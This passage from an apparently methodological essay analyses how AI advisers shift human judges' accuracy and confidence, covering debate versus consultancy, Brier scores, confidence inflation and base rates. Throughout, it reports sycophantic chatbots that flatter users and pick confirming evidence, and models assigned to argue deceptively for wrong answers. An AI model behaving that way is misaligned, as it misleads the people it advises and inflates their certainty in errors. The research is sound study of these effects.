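|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Accuracy, mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Accuracy, skeptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Brier score, all judges | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.266 → 0.335 |

Final accuracy was 10 points higher under debate than under consultancy. The gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptical ones, but the difference between the two groups could be chance (*p* = 0.13 in a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgments by the same person).

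Consultancy hardly changed overall accuracy, but the Brier score became much worse. Judges who are right 60.0% of the time and always state 60% confidence would score 0.240, and the equivalent score at the starting accuracy of 61.4% is 0.237. Lower accuracy therefore explains only about 0.003 of the 0.069 rise. The rest comes from judges' confidence matching the answers less well. By the same calculation, higher accuracy can explain about 0.023 of the 0.041 improvement under debate, which is more than half, although Rahman and colleagues interpret debate's lower Brier score as better calibration.

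All of these scores look poor compared with 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Before the conversation, judges in both conditions did worse than that, although they were right more than 60% of the time. After debate they did slightly better, and after consultancy much worse. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some questions are harder to predict than others. Here, the similar starting scores suggest that the questions in the two conditions were about equally hard.

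The reversals show where the difference in accuracy came from. Working back from the published percentages gives these approximate rates:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Initially wrong judges who switched to the right answer | 45% | 46% |
| Initially right judges who switched to the wrong answer | 15% | 31% |

Judges corrected their mistakes about equally often under debate and consultancy. Debate's main advantage was that judges abandoned fewer right answers. The difference was largest among judges who had rated their initial confidence at 40 or below. Of those who started with the right answer, 40.7% gave it up under consultancy and 11.8% under debate.

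Confidence also rose among judges whose accuracy did not change. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the conversation became 20.0 points more confident under consultancy and 9.9 points more confident under debate. Skeptical judges who were right both times became 10.4 points more confident under consultancy and 16.7 points more confident under debate.

As with B, judges' accuracy under consultancy depended heavily on whether the consultant was right. By the same kind of calculation, their final answers were correct in about 84% of sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. Their initial accuracy was about 61% or 62% in both groups. The published Brier score of 0.335 combines the two groups, and to be calibrated in both, judges would have had to be far less confident when the consultant was wrong. The paper also reports accuracy by whether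 the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer, which is relevant to the role of prior beliefs.

Rahman and colleagues also report a "truth-aligned confidence shift", which weights confidence by whether the answer is correct. If the measure adds the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, it has the same weakness as the unsquared gap. Adviser C would raise the average from 12 to 18 just by making judges surer, because they are right more often than not. Debate produced gains of about 15 points in both belief groups, while consultancy produced a gain of 6.9 points among skeptical judges and a loss of 12.6 among mainstream ones. Added confidence alone might explain a gain, but not the loss among mainstream judges.

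Differences between the judges also weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. The researchers ran the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges had therefore already had practice. Their initial accuracy was only slightly higher, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at questioning an AI, which may explain some of the 10-point gap.

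### Confidence ratings that are not probabilities

Judges in the COVID-19 study chose true or false, then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. To calculate a Brier score, researchers have to treat a rating of 30 as a 30% chance that the chosen answer is right, even though a judge who thinks an answer is less than 50% likely to be right should choose the other one.

People use the lower half of the scale anyway. In the COVID-19 study, the published percentages and significance tests suggest that about one session in eight started with a rating of 40 or below, and that the judges in those sessions were right slightly more than half the time. They were apparently using low numbers to mean "I'm guessing". In a study by Carro and colleagues that used a similar two-step question, one group of judges had an average confidence of 48.5 before reading a debate, which would be impossible if every rating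 were a coherent probability.

The Brier score can make judges who report low confidence look like poor forecasters. A judge who guesses and gives a confidence of 0 scores 1 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.50. A confidence of 50 would have given a better score of 0.25. In the COVID-19 study, if the low ratings averaged about 25, replacing them with 50 would improve the starting Brier scores by roughly 0.01, about half the amount by which they exceeded 0.25. The scale would then partly explain the judges' poor starting scores.

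The problem probably affects the scores less after the conversation, because confidence tends to rise and fewer ratings remain in the lower half of the scale. Some of the improvement under debate may therefore come from judges moving into the upper half, where their ratings make sense as probabilities. The same shift should have improved the consultancy score, so it can't explain why that score worsened to 0.335.

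Ratings in the upper half can be ambiguous too. A judge who takes 0 to mean a pure guess and 100 to mean certainty might write 60 to mean an 80% chance of being right. If that judge is right 60% of the time, the Brier score is 0.24 when researchers take the rating literally and 0.28 when they convert it to the intended probability. Published scores can therefore understate overconfidence as well as exaggerate it.

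Resolution avoids this problem because it depends on how often answers at each rating are right, not on the rating's numerical value. Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all judgments after a debate were right. The 27.6% of judgments with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0% of the time. Higher ratings therefore identified more accurate judgments, but we can't tell whether the judges were overconfident without knowing what they meant by 85.

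A clearer question would solve most of the problem. Researchers can ask for the probability that the claim is true, from 0% (certainly false) to 100% (certainly true), with 50% labelled as equally likely either way. They can also keep the two-step question but start the confidence scale at 50%. The format can also change the answers. In seven studies for a doctoral dissertation, Campbell found that people gave their favourite answer a higher probability, on average, when they distributed probabilities over all the answers than when they chose an answer and then rated it. Researchers should therefore use the same format before and after the conversation and be cautious about comparing scores between studies.

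Paying judges according to a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a judge earns £1 minus the squared error in pounds. A judge who thinks the probability is 70% can expect 79 pence by saying so, 75 pence by saying 50% and 70 pence by saying 100%. The researchers also have to explain how each number affects the payment, which makes it clear that the number is a probability. A judge who is only guessing, and might otherwise have written 0, would learn that 50 earns a certain 75 pence, while 0 earns only 50 pence on average.

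The incentive is weak for small errors, since someone who is 70% confident but reports 80% loses an average of one penny. People who dislike risk may also move their answers toward 50% to make the payment more predictable. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the £10 prize for the most accurate quiz takers rewarded right answers rather than honest confidence. A prize for only the best Brier score would encourage exaggeration in a short quiz with many participants, because someone who always claims certainty could beat every honest participant with a lucky run of correct answers.

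## Confidence inflation

Psychologists define *overconfidence* as average confidence minus accuracy, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, apply the same definition to AI. Judges who are 80% confident on average but right only 65% of the time are overconfident by 15 points. *Confidence inflation* is the change in overconfidence after contact with an adviser:

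confidence inflation = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

Unlike the Brier score, confidence inflation shows whether judges have become too sure or too hesitant. The table shows it for the invented advisers, along with two alternatives that researchers sometimes report.

| | No adviser | A (discerning) | B (agreeable) | C (certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
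| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Confidence inflation | – | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 60% | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Confidence in right answers minus confidence in wrong ones | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |

Only C inflates confidence. B scores zero because opposite errors cancel out, which is also why its calibration looks perfect. When B is wrong, the measure shows inflation even though nobody has become more confident, because accuracy has dropped. Researchers should therefore publish the changes in confidence and accuracy as well as the difference between them.

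Real advisers can probably do what C does. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how AI affects people's view of their own abilities, describes an experiment by Li and colleagues. Participants' confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it.

Confidence in wrong answers is an appealing measure because confident mistakes do the most damage, but it rises by 10 points under A even though A's judges are perfectly calibrated. People who are rightly 70% sure are still wrong 30% of the time, and they are 70% sure when they are wrong. The measure can also rise when nobody has become more confident. Suppose 40 judges are wrong, half of them 50% sure and half 70% sure. If an adviser corrects the 20 who are 50% sure, average confidence among wrong judges rises from 60% to 70%. Researchers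 can avoid this second problem by following the same people, for example those who were wrong both before and after the conversation.

The gap between judges' confidence in their right answers and in their wrong ones measures whether confidence helps to identify mistakes. An adviser that makes judges equally surer of every answer leaves the gap unchanged, so the gap can't detect C. But it can detect a change that confidence inflation misses. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time, and are 66% sure of their right answers and 51% sure of their wrong ones. With an adviser, they are still right 60% of the time, but are 56% sure of their right answers and 66% sure of their wrong ones. Average confidence is 60% both times, so there is no inflation, but judges are now surer of their mistakes than of their right answers.

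Short tests make it difficult to tell whether an individual judge is more confident when right. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on AI assistants and learning, used the area under the ROC curve to check this for each participant. The final test had a maximum score of six, and the analysis excluded 303 of the 704 participants because they had got everything right or everything wrong.

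### How a rational person becomes surer without learning anything

Many chatbots are *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with and flatter users, even when this makes them less accurate. A sycophantic adviser supports whatever the judge already thinks, rather than a fixed, assigned position. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that such an adviser can inflate confidence even in a judge who reasons perfectly from the evidence, as long as the judge doesn't know how the adviser chose that evidence.

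In their model, a person sees some initial data, *d₀*, and gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h* | *d₀*). The person then picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with a new example, *d₁*, and the person updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities:

*p*(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*) = *p*(*d₁* | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d₀*) / Σ *p*(*d₁* | *h′*) × *p*(*h′* | *d₀*)

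The sum in the denominator covers every hypothesis *h′*. It is the overall probability of seeing *d₁*, given what the person believed beforehand.

An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the real world, regardless of *h*\*. Each example multiplies the weight of a hypothesis by the example's probability under that hypothesis. Over many examples, the hypothesis that best predicts the real data ends up with the most weight, and if the true hypothesis is among the candidates, its probability approaches 1.

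A sycophantic chatbot instead picks examples that would be typical if *h*\* were true. Averaged over the hypotheses people might name, the chance that it produces *d₁* is

Σ *p*(*d₁* | *h*\*) × *p*(*h*\* | *d₀*)

This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. To find the average belief after the conversation, we multiply the updated belief for each possible example by the chance of that example, and the two sums cancel. Adding up what remains over all examples gives *p*(*h* | *d₀*), the belief people started with, so on average they have learned nothing.

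However, each person keeps receiving examples that fit the hypothesis they named, so they become more confident in it. Suppose people have to work out whether a bag of beads is 80% red or 80% blue. The bag is mostly blue, but the first few draws were misleading, so everyone thinks it is 70% likely to be mostly red. Seven in ten people therefore name red, and the rest name blue.

An honest adviser draws a bead from the real bag, and the average belief in red falls from 70% to 48%. A sycophantic adviser draws from whichever kind of bag the person named. On average, people who named red go from 70% to 80% sure of red, and people who named blue go from 30% to 52% sure of blue. Average belief in red is still 70%, and only three in ten people named the right colour. But average confidence in the named colour rises from 58% to 71%, a confidence inflation of 13 points after a single bead.

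The result that people get no further from the truth depends on how they choose which colour to name. If everyone named the likelier colour, the sycophantic adviser would raise the average belief in red to 80%. The result also depends on people treating the examples as independent evidence. Someone who knew how the adviser chose its beads would ignore them and stay at 70%.

The model doesn't assume that users are gullible or want to be right. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a similar conclusion from another formal analysis, in which an ideally rational user proposes a bolder version of an idea each time the chatbot approves the last one.

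### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on a puzzle from 1960, in which people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. They recruited 557 people online to play it with GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 (certainly incorrect) to 100 (certainly correct).

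Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, then sequences that depended on their randomly assigned condition. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a *confirming* AI might show 8-10-12, and a *disconfirming* AI might show 2-8-14. A third AI showed even numbers from a random list, whatever the guess, and a fourth had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

| AI's choice of sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
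|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth condition, the AI praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The difference in discovery rates between the confirming and disconfirming conditions could be due to chance, but the gap between the random-sequence condition and the fifth condition is much too large for that.

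Disconfirming examples may have helped less than random ones because they broke only the rule the participant had just proposed. Someone who sees 2-8-14 can move on to "increases by 6", whereas an unordered set of even numbers rules out many patterns at once.

Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming AI and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. For the AI without instructions, the evidence of inflation depends on which comparison is used. The paper doesn't report how many participants had already guessed the rule in the first round. If none had, accuracy rose by 5.9 points, about as much as confidence, and comparing the first and last rounds would show no inflation.

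The comparison with random sequences gives a very different result. Ratings can't fall below 0, so participants in that condition must have started at least 57% sure on average. The other groups had seen the same first sequence and presumably started about as sure. Participants whose AI had no instructions would then have finished at least 62% sure, although only 5.9% of them were right. Compared with the random condition, they ended 62 points more confident and 24 points less accurate, a difference in overconfidence of about 86 points. They already had most of their confidence after the first guess, so the AI's main effect was failing to show them examples that would have corrected them.

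More participants dropped out when the sequences contradicted them, which may distort these figures somewhat. In the random condition, 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. Batista and Griffiths also point out that the puzzle is abstract and little depends on the answer, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for beliefs people care about.

### Certainty about political opinions

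*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on sycophancy in political conversations, with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) explains the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. Some talked with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one that questioned them, and some with one that had no instructions. A control group discussed owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

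*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and people 4.04 points more certain. The chatbot that questioned people's views made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot without instructions would make attitudes more extreme, but it did not do so significantly.

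The third experiment separated a sycophantic chatbot's habit of telling people they are right from its habit of supplying facts that favour their side. People held more extreme attitudes after talking to a validating chatbot than after talking to a challenging one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. This fits Batista and Griffiths's model, in which the selection of evidence causes the harm and praise is unnecessary.

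These experiments show increases in certainty, but not confidence inflation as defined here. Opinions on gun control can't be scored for accuracy, so there is no accuracy to subtract from confidence, and a person who becomes 4 points more certain after hearing one side may have been too hesitant before. The "overconfidence" in the title is easier to defend for another result. After talking with sycophantic chatbots, people were more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, and they can't all have risen relative to everyone else.

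### Sycophantic advice that still improved decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that ordinary chatbots can be sycophantic and still useful. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to divide money between savings and a stock fund, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without advice, after a chat of about three minutes with a typical chatbot, or after a chat with one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

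The typical chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned. The typical chatbot instead pushed people away from their leaning, and the more sycophantic one had no clear effect on choices.

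The table gives each chatbot's effect relative to no advice, in standard deviations. The first two rows show how much the chatbots widened or narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings. Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer.

| Outcome | Typical chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in choices between people with opposite leanings | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Gap in confidence about which direction is best | −0.05 | +0.12 |
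| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |

The more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident in the direction they already leaned but didn't shift their choices further that way, so measuring only their choices would have missed the effect.

People's certainty is poor evidence that they have learned something. Conlon and Schwardmann take the increase in certainty with the typical chatbot as a sign that participants found its advice informative, and that may be true. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty at least as much, and significantly more on tasks without a correct answer. Its advice also reduced errors less, though that difference could be chance.

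For tasks with a correct answer, researchers could calculate confidence inflation directly from the study's certainty question, in which participants estimate how likely it is that the best decision lies within a narrow range around their choice. Researchers could count how often the correct answer falls within that range and compare the result with the stated certainty. They can't get confidence inflation by subtracting the error row from the certainty row, because a standard deviation of error and a standard deviation of certainty are different units.

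The results probably differ from those of the number-rule experiment because participants here received more contrary information. More than a third of the considerations the typical chatbot raised went against the participant's leaning, and these may have been the ones the participant had overlooked. In the number puzzle, participants with a false rule needed a sequence that contradicted it, so a chatbot that supplied only sequences that fit the rule gave them nothing to correct it with.

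### Approval and trust as substitutes for accuracy

Companies often judge chatbots by asking users whether they found an answer helpful or trustworthy. These ratings are cheap to collect and don't require an answer key, so they would be a convenient way to measure accuracy if more accurate answers got higher ratings.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested this with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the baseline had no instructions. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended on the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

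The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with a randomly assigned version. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. Ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, although the strongly sycophantic one was far easier to talk out of a right answer.

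Ranking these chatbots by user ratings would have put the most reliable one last. But the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so participants may never have seen the chatbots give in to a false claim. The instructions also changed the chatbots' tone, and people may have disliked the way the accuracy-first version disagreed with them.

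The accuracy figures also measure the chatbots, not the people who used them. Participants' opinions changed about equally often with all four versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the baseline, but without an answer key we can't tell whether those people had been too confident. The closest thing to a measure of users' performance comes from a second study, in which 198 people revised emails with advice from one of the versions. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

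Other experiments show how much ratings depend on things unrelated to accuracy:

- Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that disagreed as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both to take a side.
- Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal conflicts. Iyer explains that one experiment used disputes in which most people had judged the user to be in the wrong. Participants who read sycophantic replies felt more in the right, and they rated those replies as better and more trustworthy.
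- In the research that the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes, people became sceptical when a chatbot adopted their opinion and also complimented them. When it adopted their opinion without the compliments, many found it more authentic.

Ratings don't always favour sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). But in experiments where AI talked people into or out of conspiracy beliefs, the AI that promoted the theories got higher ratings. Since high ratings can go with either accuracy or inaccuracy, researchers need to measure accuracy as well. Trust ratings are still worth collecting because they may predict whether people will come back to a chatbot and follow its advice.

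### Confidence that better evidence justifies

People should become more confident when they hear good evidence. The measure is meant to allow for this by subtracting the change in accuracy from the change in confidence. A's judges become 10 points more confident and 10 points more accurate, so the measure correctly shows no inflation.

The subtraction works only on average over many questions. Good evidence occasionally points to a wrong answer, and a judge who reasonably follows it is confident but mistaken. On a single question, this judge looks the same as one the adviser has fooled.

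A more serious problem is that overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017), participants underestimated their chances on an easy first level, which 87% of them passed, and overestimated their chances on the harder levels that followed. They lowered their estimates as the task got harder, but not by enough.

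Language models show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the correct age. On the hardest version, which allowed an error of only one year, the models were 34.2% confident on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easier versions they tended to be underconfident.

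Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical. Difficulty affects confidence only through people's imperfect sense of how hard a question is, so confidence moves less than accuracy does. An adviser that changes accuracy can therefore change overconfidence even if it has no separate effect on confidence. Suppose accuracy and confidence both start at 60%, and confidence always moves half as far as accuracy. An honest adviser that raises accuracy to 80% raises confidence to 70%, which counts as −10 points of inflation. An adviser that lowers accuracy to 40% lowers confidence to 50%, which counts as +10 points, even though judges are less confident than before.

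The effect could be large in real experiments. If quiz takers' confidence had not changed in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the measure would still have shown 15 points of inflation when Claude argued for wrong answers and 12 points of deflation when it argued for right ones. Both figures would only duplicate information already in the accuracy scores.

Giving the control group the same questions removes differences in difficulty that come from the test, but not those that the adviser creates by making questions easier or harder to answer. To account for these, researchers could plot the solo group's average confidence on each question against its accuracy on that question, which shows how confident people normally are at each level of accuracy. They could then compare judges who met the adviser with solo judges who were right equally often. This comparison would show that C's judges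 are 90% confident where people working alone are 60% confident.

This comparison needs a large solo group. In a small one, a few bad guesses can make a question look harder than it is, and confidence on that question will then seem too high. Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the difficulty of their questions from official life tables instead of from the answers. The control group should also answer the same confidence questions as everyone else. *Rating our certainty* found that merely asking people how confident they were made their attitudes more extreme and their factual estimates less extreme.

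## How base rates and prior beliefs distort the measures

An adviser's score depends partly on how often the experimenters made it argue for the truth. Call this share of honest advice *q*. For the three invented advisers, *q* is one half. Judges advised by B, which makes them more ready to agree, are right 80% of the time when B is right and 40% when B is wrong, so

accuracy with B = 80*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 40*q*

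Adviser A makes judges more discerning, and they are right 70% of the time at any value of *q*. Judges advised by B are therefore right more often than A's once *q* exceeds 0.75, although neither adviser has changed.

| Share of honest advice | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B | Accuracy from always copying the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 70% | 75% |
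| 0.90 | 70% | 76% | 90% |

Whenever B's judges beat A's, they would do better still by copying the adviser without thinking.

A similar calculation shows when a real adviser helps. If honest advice raises accuracy by *g* points and dishonest advice lowers it by *l* points, people gain on average when the share of honest advice, *q*, is greater than *l* / (*g* + *l*). The table applies this formula to the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, where a coin toss decided whether the adviser argued for the right answer.

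| Adviser | Gain from honest advice | Loss from dishonest advice | Break-even share of honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2 points | 15.1 points | 0.55 |
| Claude, without the 12 easiest questions | 15.3 points | 10.9 points | 0.42 |
| Human persuaders | 7.8 points | 7.8 points | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8.3 points | 17.5 points | 0.68 |

Claude raises people's accuracy above that of people answering alone only if it is honest more than about 55% of the time. Judging by the published standard deviations, this break-even point could be off by roughly 12 percentage points either way, and dropping a dozen easy questions moves it by about as much. DeepSeek's higher break-even point comes from a different set of questions and a more accurate solo group, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek is the more harmful adviser.

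These figures also assume that people would respond to each piece of advice in the same way if *q* were different, which is probably false. Quiz takers followed Claude less after it had argued against a right answer and they had stayed confident in that answer. If the adviser were honest 95% of the time, they would have fewer such experiences and would probably trust it more, which would increase both the gain from its honest advice and the loss from the rest.

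### What judges already knew

A judge who ignores the adviser still ends on the adviser's assigned position whenever it matches the judge's own answer. In the quiz, such a judge would "follow" about 70% of truthful attempts and 30% of deceptive ones. The overall follow rate would be 50% if half the advice were honest and 66% if 90% were, which is close to the 67.5% that Claude achieved in the actual quiz.

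Prior knowledge can also reverse a comparison between truthful and deceptive persuasion. Measured by accuracy, truthful persuasion looks almost twice as effective, because quiz takers ended on Claude's answer 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% when it was wrong. After subtracting how often people would have chosen the same answer on their own, the effect is 12.2 percentage points for truthful persuasion and 15.1 for deceptive persuasion, so deception looks slightly more effective.

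But truthful persuasion had fewer answers it could change. Only about 30 in 100 quiz takers would have been wrong without help, and Claude corrected a net 41% of them. About 70 in 100 would have been right, and Claude misled a net 22% of those. By this measure, truthful persuasion is again stronger.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this *ceiling effect* may have hidden some of the benefit of truthful persuasion, and suggest choosing questions that people answer correctly about half the time. Accuracy would then have equal room to rise or fall, and all three comparisons would rank truthful and deceptive persuasion in the same order.

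### The share of true claims in the test

The mix of true and false claims has a similar effect. Suppose one group of judges accepts 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, while a more credulous group accepts 90% and 50%. Both have a discernment of 40 points, and both are right 70% of the time if half the claims are true. The first group's accuracy stays at 70% whatever the mix, but the credulous group's rises to 86% if 90% of the claims are true and falls to 54% if only 10% are.

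Base rates also distort the Brier score. If 90% of the claims are true, someone who can't tell true claims from false ones can still score 0.09 by giving every claim a 90% chance of being true. That is far better than the 0.21 that A's judges scored on a balanced test.

Base rates also determine how much trust an adviser deserves. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs and estimated the chance that the person shown was over 21. An AI then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. The AI recommended "over" for about 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under.

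Half the people in the photographs were over 21, so an "over" recommendation was right 73% of the time. At a youth club where only 10% of visitors were over 21, an "over" recommendation from an AI with the same error rates would be right only 24% of the time. A participant who learned to trust the recommendation in the experiment would be badly misled at the club.

### Percentage points and log-odds

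A 10-point shift can require very different amounts of evidence, depending on where the judge started. To compare shifts by the evidence behind them, researchers can convert each probability *p* to *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In this form, Bayes' rule becomes addition. A person's new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves a person from 50% to 60%, from 85% to 89.5%, or from 97% to 98%. The first move is ten times as large as the last in percentage points, but all three are the same size in log-odds (0.41). A move from 85% to 90% is only slightly larger (0.46).

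On the log-odds scale, Claude's truthful and deceptive persuasion were about equally effective in the quiz. Compared with people working alone, truthful persuasion increased the log-odds of choosing Claude's answer by 0.69 and deceptive persuasion by 0.65. For DeepSeek, the increases were 0.51 and 0.80. A ceiling effect might therefore explain why Claude's deceptive persuasion had a larger effect in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale it doesn't fully explain the difference for DeepSeek.

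Log-odds have their own problems. Ratings of 0 and 100 become infinite, so researchers must replace them with values such as 1 and 99, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Small slider movements near the ends of the scale also produce large changes in log-odds, with a move from 98 to 99 counting about as much as one from 50 to 67. And a rating of how strongly someone supports a policy isn't a probability, so Bayes' rule doesn't justify converting it to log-odds.

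On both scales, how much people update depends on their starting estimate. When the AI in the photograph experiment said "over 21" to participants who had given that a chance of 10% or less, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those who started between 40% and 50% rose by only about 8 points. When participants were already at least 90% sure and the AI agreed, the average change was less than one point. The same recommendation shifted average estimates by anywhere from less than 1 point to about 29, so an adviser may appear more persuasive in a study that recruits more people who firmly oppose the assigned position.

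The difference between the two shifts is larger in log-odds. The shift from 2.5% to 31.8% is about 2.9, while the shift from 45% to 53% is 0.3. If the AI's opinion is independent of the participant's, applying Bayes' rule with the AI's error rates would add 1.0 in both cases, taking the first group to only 7% but the second to 69%.

The first group may have responded more sensibly than this comparison suggests. Participants' initial estimates fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, which means many of those who answered 2.5% had no good reason to be so sure. Being contradicted by the AI was a good reason to become less certain. Researchers who report a single average shift should also report results separately for different starting beliefs.

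An average can also hide many judges who didn't change their answers. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of 7,200 trials in which 240 people repeatedly worked with an AI, found that people often didn't change their stated beliefs at all. When they did, they updated considerably more than the overall average suggested. Some of the unchanged answers may reflect stubbornness, but others may come from people rounding or not bothering to adjust the slider.

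### Changes that nobody argued for

People sometimes change an answer without being persuaded. Someone who is guessing may be right the first time and wrong the second, or the reverse. Regression to the mean therefore affects right-or-wrong answers as well as ratings. If everyone guessed afresh each time with a 60% chance of being right, accuracy would rise from 0% to 60% among those who started wrong and fall from 100% to 60% among those who started right. Researchers could mistakenly credit an adviser for the rise and blame the adviser for the fall.

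The consultancy sessions in the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues give an idea of how common such changes are.

| Judge's first answer | Answer the consultant defended | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

In the first and last rows, the consultant supported the answer the judge already favored, but judges in 31 of these 225 sessions (14%) switched to the other answer. Some may have had second thoughts, and others may have found the consultant's case so weak that they began to doubt the answer.

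Comparing judges who gave the same first answer removes most of this problem, because their consultants were randomly assigned a side. Among judges whose first answer was right, a consultant defending the wrong answer lowered final accuracy by 40 points compared with one defending the right answer. Among judges whose first answer was wrong, a consultant defending the right answer raised it by 56 points.

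### Selection by disagreement

An adviser can only change the answer of someone who disagrees with it, so it seems natural to look at disagreements separately. Rahman and colleagues report that when the consultant opposed the judge's first answer, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Judges gave in to the consultant in about 60% of these sessions, more often when it was right (75%) than when it was wrong (51%), although Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement often makes people resist.

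Accuracy fell because of which consultants ended up in this group. About 61% of judges' first answers were right, and a consultant who disagrees with a right answer must be wrong. Consultants who disagreed were therefore wrong in 140 of 223 sessions, although they were wrong in only about half of all sessions. If judges are initially right with probability *a*, and this is unrelated to whether the adviser is right, then

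share of disagreeing advisers who are right = *q*(1 − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*)

When *q* is one half, this equals 1 − *a*, or 39% for these judges. The actual figure was 37%. If the consultants had been honest 90% of the time, those who disagreed with the judge would have been right in about 85% of cases, and giving in to them would usually have been wise.

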